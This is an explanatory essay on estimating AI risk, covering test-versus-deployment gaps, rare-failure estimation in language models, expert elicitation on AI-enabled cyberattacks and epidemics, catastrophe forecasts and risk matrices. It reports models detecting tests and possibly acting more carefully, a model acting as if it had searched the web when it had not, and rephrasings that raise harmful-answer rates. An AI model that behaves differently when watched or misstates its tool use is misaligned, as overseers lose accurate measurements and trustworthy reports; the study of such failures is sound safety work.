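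Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing their rate takes fewer miles. At about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, the same calculation requires only 3.9 million miles without an injury. The taxi company Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. Human drivers at the national rates would have had about one death and 77 injuries over that distance. Zero deaths would have been weak evidence of a lower death rate, since there was a one-in-three chance of that even at the human rate, but 20 injuries would have been strong evidence of a lower injury rate.

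Once fleets have driven hundreds of millions of miles, the main difficulty shifts from gathering enough evidence to deciding what to compare it with. National crash rates include driving on rural roads at night, which a city taxi may never do. The company will also have changed the software many times, so the total mixes old versions with new ones. Analysts also have to choose which event to count. If a speeding driver hits a stationary driverless taxi and dies, the crash counts as "a fatal crash involving the taxi" but not as "a fatal crash caused by the taxi".

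The health service could also launch its chatbot and count the injuries. If it counted ten in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about five to eighteen a year, provided that doctors had connected every injury to the chatbot. A large deployment can therefore provide evidence that no affordable test could, but it exposes the public to the risk in the meantime.

### When tests differ from real use

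The rule of three assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones, independent of each other, and that the chatbot is the same in the test as in use. Each of these assumptions is doubtful for a learned model.

Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the testers wrote 500 questions and had a program produce 200 variations of each by changing names, ages and spelling. If the chatbot handles all variations of a question alike, the testers have in effect run only 500 tests, not 100,000. The upper bound is then 3 in 500, or 60,000 injuries a year.

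The sample may also leave out the questions that matter. Testers who are young and healthy might never ask about blood thinners such as warfarin, and they could have any number of error-free conversations about hay fever without learning how the chatbot handles those questions. Littlewood and Strigini had already pointed out that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

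An attacker makes this worse by searching for inputs that make the model fail. A model can be very sensitive to wording even when nobody is trying to trick it. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase harmful questions in 25 ways without changing their meaning. For one question about spreading hostility to foreigners, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B at about 1 in 8 million, but for one rephrasing it was 28%. A failure rate averaged over ordinary users therefore shows little about what a persistent attacker can achieve.

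Updates limit how long a test result stays valid. If the health service changed its language model four times a year and ran 3 million test conversations each time, it would need 12 million a year, which is more conversations than its patients have in that time. It could reuse some of the old evidence if it knew that the new model was similar in the ways that matter, but the tests are usually run to find that out. NIST also warns that some risks may be latent at first and increase as a system adapts.

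Finally, a model may detect that it is in a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers gave transcripts from GPT-5.2 to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The copies classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions. Detecting a test may not change how a model behaves, but if it makes the model more careful, the measured failure rate will be too low, and more tests of the same kind will not correct it.

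To make tests more realistic, Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of the new model's failure rate after release. In these simulated conversations, signs that the model suspected a test were nearly as rare as in real use.

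The researchers compared forecasts for several releases with what happened afterwards, using about 1.3 million conversations. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It did better mainly on the rates that changed.

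The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to technical differences between the simulation and the real service, which they may be able to remove. Even so, if a forecast of ten injuries a year were too low by the same factor, the real number would be 210.

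The health service could use the method once it had a year of real conversations, but it would have nothing to replay before the first launch. Outsiders can use public collections of conversations instead. The average error was a factor of 2.4 with one such collection, WildChat, and 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. Even a realistic simulation can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%.

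### What machine learning calls risk

Machine learning researchers also use the word "risk", for a quantity they measure all the time. It is the average loss of a model f on data from a distribution D:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the loss, a number that is larger when the model's answer is worse. E stands for the average over D. Nobody can observe every possible input, so researchers estimate the risk from a sample of n examples:

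R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a model gets one question in ten wrong, its risk is 0.1.

Adversarial risk is the average loss when an opponent may alter each input in the most damaging way:

R_adv(f) = E[max ℓ(f(x′), y)], with x′ chosen from S(x)

S(x) is the set of permitted alterations, for example all versions of a question with up to three letters changed. Suppose the model answers nine of ten questions correctly as written, but changing up to three letters can make it answer five of those nine incorrectly. Its adversarial risk is then 0.6, because an opponent can get wrong answers to six of the ten questions.

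Neither quantity measures harm. Suppose one chatbot gets 1% of its answers wrong, but only about the opening hours of pharmacies, and another gets one answer in 100,000 wrong by approving a fatal combination of medicines. With a loss of 1 for every error, the second has a thousandth of the first one's risk, yet it is far more dangerous. The loss that developers use to train a language model on text is even less related to harm, because it measures how well the model predicts the next word, and a model can predict bad medical advice very well.

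The formula would give the expected harm per conversation, R, if D were patients' real conversations and ℓ were the severity of what happened to them. But ℓ would then have to depend on whether the pharmacist intervened and whether the patient took the tablets, and the data that developers train on doesn't include this information.

Adversarial risk also leaves out how likely anyone is to make the damaging alteration, and it depends heavily on S(x), the set of allowed alterations. Changing three letters is a milder attack than rewriting the whole question. If S(x) includes every possible rewriting, nearly every model may fail on nearly every question, and the measure will no longer distinguish between models.

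Training on average loss is also one reason rare failures persist. Parulekar and Liu (2026) explain in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a model can do well on average and still produce very bad outputs for a small set of unusual inputs. These outputs barely affect the average, so training does little to remove them.

### Estimating failures that no test has shown

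Several research groups are trying to estimate the probability of rare failures without running millions of tests. One approach, importance sampling, deliberately makes failures more common during testing, then corrects the estimate to account for the increase.

Suppose researchers alter a chatbot so that it gives a particular dangerous answer one time in ten. They can calculate that this answer is 100,000 times more likely in the altered version than in the original. In 1,000 trials of the altered version, they see it about 100 times. They count each occurrence as 1/100,000 of one, so the estimate for the original chatbot is 100 × (1/100,000) ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. They would probably not have seen the answer at all in 1,000 trials of the original.

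Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on three very small models with one, two and four layers. They fed the models random strings of text and asked how often each model would choose a particular next token, which is a word or part of a word. They established the true probabilities with about 4 billion samples and selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model, usually too few for ordinary sampling to produce the token even once.

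Two of the methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that would make the model choose the token. Another recorded the model's internal state just before it chose a token, split each state into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part, so 1,000 runs gave a million artificial states. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. Importance sampling did best, followed by the recombination method, and both beat ordinary sampling.

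Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't depend on finding an example of the failure. They compare the problem to a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that looks random. Finding a text that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the string's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model might likewise have a failure that nobody can trigger on purpose but whose probability is still worth knowing.

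Parulekar and Liu used the same models and found weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The recombination method assumes that the two parts of the internal state vary independently, and its estimates tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

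Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into stages, much as the reactor analysts did. It starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, varies them slightly, and repeats with a stricter standard. If a tenth of the states pass at each of nine stages, the estimate is one in a billion. These estimates were less biased, but some were far too low. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method generally did best. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. The recombination method, though generally less accurate, might therefore be the better choice for a health service that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a fatal error.

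Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst results of a test. A question can have a small chance of producing a bad answer even if the first answer is fine. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this chance for each test question, take the ten highest values, and project the maximum among many more questions.

The projection uses a pattern from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. If the pattern holds, each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. An invented example, in which the factor is two-thirds, shows how this works:

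| Number of questions | Logarithm (base 10) of the highest probability | Highest probability of a bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | About 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | About 1 in 60 |

The forecast is that someone among 100,000 users will ask a question with a 1-in-60 chance of a bad answer, but a developer who saw only the first two rows might think the model was safe.

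Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all their settings for this task, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% underestimated the true value. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one specific sentence, because checking every possible harmful answer was impractical. They also drew both sets of requests from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works when users change their behaviour.

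Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a bad answer to a given question with a method that takes less compute. They use importance sampling with a deliberately less safe version of the model, and a second model judges whether each full answer is harmful. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Their test of Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful questions shows why such estimates are needed. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each question, at least one was harmful for 74% of them.

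In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues extended importance sampling to much rarer outputs, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They tested more than 300 events on two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the computation needed to prepare the altered model. On the smaller model, 95% of repeated estimates for events this rare were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

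That accuracy is impressive for events that ordinary tests would almost never reveal, but the margin is wide for a safety decision. With an error that large in either direction, if the estimate is ten injuries a year, the true number could be less than one or as high as 160. Yang and colleagues also chose events whose probabilities they could verify, such as particular tokens appearing in the output. Nobody has an equally reliable check for "advice that will injure this patient". The method also covers only the model's random choices for a fixed input, so the health service would still need to know what its patients ask.

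Even without these techniques, the service could make better use of its tests by concentrating them on the most dangerous questions. Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for rare failures, with a correction for the uneven sample. In the earlier example, 200,000 of the 10 million conversations a year concerned combinations of medicines. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 2,000 of these. If the service found no failures among them, the upper bound for this group would be 3/2,000 × 200,000, or 300 injuries a year. If it used all 100,000 tests on combinations of medicines and found no failures, the bound would fall to six injuries a year.

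The other 9.8 million conversations would then have no tests. If the service split its tests equally, the upper bounds would be 12 injuries a year for combinations of medicines and 588 for everything else. Whether an equal split is good depends on how dangerous the doctors think the other conversations are, and they have to judge that before the tests are run.

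## Whether expert judgement can fill the gap

The doctors who decide which conversations to test can check their guesses against the results. Nobody can test a deliberate attack all the way from the first plan to the injured patients, and the worst attacks have no past cases to count. In such cases, analysts ask experts for probabilities through a set procedure called expert elicitation, as nuclear regulators have long done.

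An expert who gives one probability for a whole disaster leaves other people little to check, so analysts usually split the disaster into steps, as the Reactor Safety Study did, and ask experts about each one. Touzet and colleagues argue that scenarios and estimates should be used together, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture and people can't weigh costs against benefits without them.

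### A chain of four steps

Suppose the health service wants to know the chance that a criminal gang will use an AI model to shut down its booking system next year. Four things have to happen. Experts estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Best estimate | If the truth is half | If the truth is double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang decides to attack the service | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
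| It gets an AI model to help, despite the safeguards | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| It breaks into the network | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| It shuts the system down before staff can stop it | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| All four | 1% | 0.06% | 16% |

The assumption about earlier steps matters because a gang that can get past a model's safeguards is probably more skilled than most, and so more likely to break into the network. With that assumption, the analyst can multiply the four figures:

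P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

The vertical bar means "given". An expert who gets within a factor of two on questions like these has done well. But if every estimate is off by that much, the answer could be anywhere from 1 in 1,600 to about 1 in 6, a 256-fold range.

The extremes require all four errors to go in the same direction. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty on a logarithmic scale grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each step's range, from half to double the estimate, has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the whole chain is roughly 0.25% to 4%.

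Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is hard to defend for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an AI model that is good at creating malicious software will probably also be good at helping it escape detection.

Correlation between the errors also changes the average. Suppose the best estimates multiply to 1%, and the true value at each of the four steps is equally likely to be half or double the best estimate. The average probability of a shutdown is then 2.4% if the errors are independent and 8% if they all go the same way. An analyst could ask the experts about the correlations too, but a model with five inputs has ten pairs to ask about, and one with ten inputs has 45.

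The chain is more reliable for comparisons. If a new AI model raises the third probability from 0.25 to 0.35 and the other three figures stay the same, the total rises by 40%, whatever those figures are. The health service could therefore learn by what proportion the new model increases its risk without knowing the original level.

### From hacking puzzles to probabilities

SaferAI, a research organisation that works on AI risk management, began with a single step in a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malicious software for an attack on a large company. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated that the group would have a 25% chance of success without help from an AI model.

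The experts then imagined models of increasing ability and, for each one, saw the hardest puzzle it could solve from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest of the five puzzles and five and a half hours on the hardest. On average, the experts thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success to 30–35% and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

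These figures came from very few people. Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven stayed to the end, and the researchers excluded answers from two who had misread the question. The experts worked in two separate groups, and each person gave one estimate before a discussion and another after it. These are the estimates for the fourth puzzle:

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
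| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The gap between the group averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. Group A reasoned that many gangs lack technical skill, so a model this good would help them a lot. Group B thought real attacks are much messier than puzzles and few criminals know how to get good work out of a model. Murray and colleagues suggest that the greatest uncertainty may be about which measurements matter in the real world, and that more puzzles of this kind won't reduce it.

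Discussion helped clear up misunderstandings. One expert lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30%. But discussion may also have drawn each group towards its own consensus, in which case an expert's answer depended partly on their group. Five people are too few to tell whether this happened.

SaferAI then built complete models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the risk of each as

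Expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

The probability of success depends on a chain of steps taken from a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. All nine worked on the same scenario, in which criminals lock the data of a small or medium-sized company and demand a ransom. The scenario had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so each expert faced up to 50 questions, in two rounds. For each question, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two.

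The experts agreed much more closely on probabilities than on quantities such as the number of attackers. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the value without it, and another gave the same estimate at every level of AI capability.

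Murray and colleagues also examined how well the experts judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has a reason to be less sure of it and should give a wider range. The correlation between an estimate's distance from the others and the width of its range averaged only 0.38, and for one expert it was 0.08. Some of the ranges are therefore a poor guide to how far off the estimate might be.

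Repeating this for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security experts. They could compare its estimates with human ones only on the ransom scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was more than ten times the model's.

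In the models, the best AI available in late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two. The simulated experts had argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but they had also given narrower ranges than those in the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, so part of the reduction came from the method. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they published so that other experts could say precisely where they disagree.

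Analysts could ask experts directly for the expected damage. An experienced person might account for effects that the chain of steps leaves out, such as gangs rushing to copy a profitable attack, or companies improving their defences after heavy losses, which SaferAI's models exclude by holding defences constant. But experts who answer one broad question may each imagine a different attack, and nobody can then see why their answers differ. It would be better to ask experts to estimate both the total damage and each step, because a large gap between the direct estimate and the product of the steps would suggest that the chain lacks something important.

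### A model with no outcomes to check

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to work out what risk models still need. The team lists many unsolved problems, even though several of its members build such models themselves and four of them work at SaferAI.

No list of scenarios is complete, so the total is probably too low. It may still be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but a regulator that wants to know whether the risk is below a limit needs an upper bound, and adding up nine scenarios can't provide one.

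Validation is even harder. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have never happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. The participants suggested some partial remedies. Researchers can test single steps in controlled trials, for example by giving some novices an AI model and others only the internet, and compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the answer most, which shows where better evidence would be most useful.

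Another suggestion is to build several models on different assumptions. Two models might differ by a factor of ten in the damage they predict and still rank three safeguards in the same order, which would be enough for someone deciding which to buy first. Agreement is weaker evidence if the models share an assumption, such as that defences stay constant, because they could then all be wrong in the same way.

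The participants also wanted modellers to record the assumptions behind each input and the evidence for them, and to revise the model when a new AI system or a new kind of attack overturns an assumption. Such a record would serve much the same purpose as Aven's rating of the strength of knowledge. The participants were divided over using AI models as experts. People who understand both AI and a field such as virology are scarce and expensive, but an AI model that estimates the risk of AI is judging systems of its own kind, and no one has outcomes to check its estimates against and correct them.

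Some of the proposals concern institutions. An organisation that helps a developer with its risk model should not audit that model later. Detailed scenarios could help attackers, so the public might see the general findings while trusted technical bodies see the details. A developer that reports a danger before it has a remedy may need legal protection, because without it the developer will have a good reason not to report.

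### Forecasting an epidemic

Risk researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked about a whole event but varied the assumptions. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, studied the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. A summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives the experts' median answers:

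| Assumption | Probability of the epidemic in one year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with two safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards are anti-jailbreak measures and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. Small differences in yearly risk add up over time. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 0.3% gives a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 1.5% gives 14%.

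Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, the institute and its partner SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

Under probability theory, an expert's estimate of 0.3% must be a weighted average of the risk if AI passes the test and the risk if it doesn't. If the expert puts the risk at 1.5% when AI passes, they can give passing at most a one-in-five chance, because 0.2 × 1.5% is already 0.3%. (The medians of a group need not fit together so exactly.) On learning that AI had passed, such an expert should have raised the estimate from 0.3% to about 1.5%. An expert who didn't would have had to explain what was wrong with the earlier answer.

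One advantage of conditional forecasts is that experts commit to changing their minds before they know the test result. But these experts turned out to be poor at predicting AI progress, and no one has yet been able to check whether they were right about biology. Passing a test may increase the risk fivefold, or by much less.

A later exercise tested forecasters on something closer to the harm. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work in molecular biology, and the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their forecasts of biological risk moved into a much narrower range after they had seen the results and each other's forecasts. They may all have learned the same thing from the results, or some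 of them may have moved towards the majority.

### Different probabilities for different disasters

The most quoted probabilities concern AI catastrophes in general, and they vary enormously. Comparing them requires checking what each person was asked.

| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's expert panel | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population | By 2030 | 0.3% |
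| | | By 2050 | 2% |
| Four AI models | A catastrophe on the same scale, with AI as the proximate cause | By 2030 | 0.47% |
| | | By 2050 | 6% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Human extinction, according to the institute | "Next few decades" | 25% |
| Survey of 272 experts | For each of 18 kinds of AI risk, an outcome such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2025–2030 | Over 10% |

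The events in the first two rows are nearly the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's question, which its members answered in May and June 2026. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the AI models' forecasts, which date from September, and calls the two questions similar.

Amodei's figure is harder to interpret. The institute took it from a September 2025 Axios report about his "p(doom)", a loose term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Some people use it only for extinction, while others include a permanent loss of human control. If Amodei meant extinction caused directly by AI, he has to give the panel's event a probability of at least 25% over the same period, since extinction would kill more than 10% of people. His estimate would then be more than ten times the panel's. But if his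 25% includes a future in which most people survive under a lasting dictatorship, it could be compatible with a low probability of mass death.

The survey's results look much more alarming than the panel's, but the survey asked about far smaller disasters. The panel's threshold of 10% of the world's population is about 800 million deaths, 800 times the survey's threshold. The survey's financial threshold is even easier to reach, because cybercrime already does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the survey, gives these figures for a business-as-usual scenario. The University of Queensland (2026) adds that the survey also counted the global collapse of democracy and civil rights as catastrophic, and that with practical safeguards only five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%.

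Someone could therefore agree with both the panel's 0.3% and the survey's 10%. The panel's 0.3% is also unrelated to the biologists' 0.3%, which is the estimated chance of an epidemic in a single year, whether or not AI is involved.

### Forecasts by AI models

Every week, the four AI models produce forecasts for a public dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook*, or AIRO (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts.

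At the launch, the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). For 2100, their median forecast was 12.3%, compared with 5% from the expert panel. The models also forecast how fast AI would improve over the next six months. When they assumed faster progress than they had forecast, their probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was about 1.4 times as high.

Models can answer hundreds of such questions without fatigue, and they can take account of last week's news. But the four models' answers aren't independent, because all four models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, they learned from much of the same text, and a model that searches the web may well find the expert panel's published figures. The closeness of 0.47% and 0.3% is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

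### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their first reason is the lack of a suitable reference class, a group of similar past events such as the building fires that Knight's insurers counted. One person might look at earlier technologies, none of which killed 10% of humanity, and another at species that met a more intelligent competitor. They would get very different probabilities, and the data would not show which comparison was better.

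A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, even though it never has, because they have tested the laws of motion many times. No tested theory predicts what very capable AI systems will do.

That leaves personal judgement, which people might trust if the forecasters had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can build such a record on unique or very rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%. After ten years without one, the evidence favours the second by a factor of only 1.1, because both thought a catastrophe in that decade was unlikely. It would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to favour the second by 20 to one.

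One reply, also made in the dispute over terrorism, is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a government would normally spend up to £2 million to prevent a death, and the two safeguards against epidemics would cost £1 billion a year. They are worth the money if they prevent at least 500 deaths a year on average. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people, the safeguards must therefore reduce its yearly probability by at least 0.5 percentage points. A government that rejects them on grounds of cost has acted as if the reduction were smaller. The biologists' median estimates imply a reduction of 0.85 percentage points.

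This reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to. The government only has to decide whether the reduction is above or below half a point, so it doesn't need a precise figure if every plausible estimate is on the same side. If the estimates fall on both sides, the choice depends on the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. A minister might also quote 0.85 as though someone had measured it.

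### What a good record shows

Another reply is that forecasters can earn trust on questions that are answered sooner. AI models have now done so, with one matching superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test. A forecaster with a poor record on next year's events shouldn't be trusted much about 2050, so a good record is some evidence in a forecaster's favour. It suggests that they weigh evidence sensibly and don't overreact to the news.

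However, the usual scores hardly register the errors that matter most for rare disasters. A common one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. On average, a wrong probability adds the square of its error to the score:

| True probability | Forecast | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
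| 50% | 60% | 0.1² = 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.009² = 0.000081 |

The second forecaster understated the danger tenfold, but their penalty is less than a hundredth of the first forecaster's. Someone could rank first among forecasters and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every very unlikely event.

Testers could partly solve this by asking about many unlikely events at once. If a forecaster gives 1,000 of them a probability of 0.5% each, about five should happen, and if 50 did, the forecaster's probabilities would be much too low. But the events would have to be things like surprise election results or sudden bankruptcies, which have happened many times before. A forecaster who is good at predicting those might not be good at predicting a kind of disaster that has never happened.

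Short-range questions may be most useful for testing individual steps in a scenario. One such step was AI matching the virologists, and the forecasters got its date badly wrong. Another is how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory. Answers to such questions can correct parts of a forecast within a year or two. The last steps, from a capable criminal to a hundred thousand deaths, will remain a matter of judgement for as long as the safeguards work.

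### Asking insurers for a price

Insurers have experience pricing events with few precedents. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, points out that the US government has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

The exercise would be most useful for estimating severity. Given a detailed scenario, an insurer can work out from its contracts what it would have to pay. It may also discover that many customers depend on the same system. Suppose it insures 100 hospitals, each with a 1% chance a year of a shutdown that costs £50 million. That is an average of one claim a year. If the shutdowns are independent, the insurer will almost never face more than five in a year. If all the hospitals use the same AI model and would fail together, the average is the same, but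 each year there is a 1% chance that the insurer has to pay £5 billion at once.

Insurers also need a probability to set a premium, and they know no more about it than anyone else. For one hospital with the four-step risk described earlier, the expected cost is £500,000 a year at the best estimate of 1%. If the experts were wrong by a factor of two at every step, the expected cost could be between about £31,000 and £8 million. An insurer has a stronger reason than most forecasters to get the probability right, because it loses money if the premium is too low and loses customers if it is too high. But the event is so rare that an insurer might charge too little for decades before finding out.

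Insurance prices also reflect only insured losses. If a patient died because the booking system was down, the death would not affect prices unless the hospital or its supplier had to pay compensation. No insurer could pay the claims from a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so premiums would not reflect whether the chance of one was 2% or 25%.

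## Whether likelihood and severity fit into one rating

Once the health service has a likelihood and a severity for every danger on its list, it still has to decide which to deal with first. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Staff find the row and column that fit a hazard and read its rating from the cell where they meet. The health service's matrix might look like this:

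| Likelihood | Minor harm | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (at least once a month) | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (at least once a year) | Low | Medium | High |
| Rare (less often) | Low | Low | Medium |

Ten serious injuries a year is less than one a month, so the chatbot's wrong advice about medicines gets a medium rating.

The labels on the rows and columns can be words or numbers. For likelihood, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives the examples "remote" and a yearly chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at one site.

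A risk matrix fits on one page, needs no mathematics and lets people from different departments discuss different dangers in the same terms. According to *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015), the UK's National Health Service wanted a matrix that was simple, gave consistent results whatever the user's profession, and covered clinical, financial and reputational risks. The World Health Organization uses matrices for disease outbreaks and drinking water.

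### When a matrix ranks hazards backwards

Tony Cox, who criticized the terrorism formula, also examined the mathematics of these tables in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that very different risks often get the same rating. In the health service's matrix, one serious injury a year and eleven a year are both rated medium.

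A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. Cox's simplest example is a two-by-two matrix in which frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A hazard above 0.5 on both scales is rated high, one below 0.5 on both is rated low, and the rest are rated medium. In the example, each hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, so the more frequent hazards are milder.

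| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Rating | Frequency × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |

Hazard B has more than twice the expected harm of hazard A but gets the lower rating. The matrix also misranks every other pair of a low-rated and a medium-rated hazard on this line, because the low-rated hazards all have a product of at least 0.125 and the medium-rated ones all fall below that. Cox called such a matrix "worse than useless" because someone who tossed a coin would pick the worse of two such hazards half the time, while someone who trusted the matrix never would.

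*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) also compares two fuel leaks, using a matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. An ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak gets a medium rating, while the second gets a high one. But the first leak spills 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times as much as the second. The error occurs because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so a leak that happens 840 times a week is treated as no more frequent than one that happens once.

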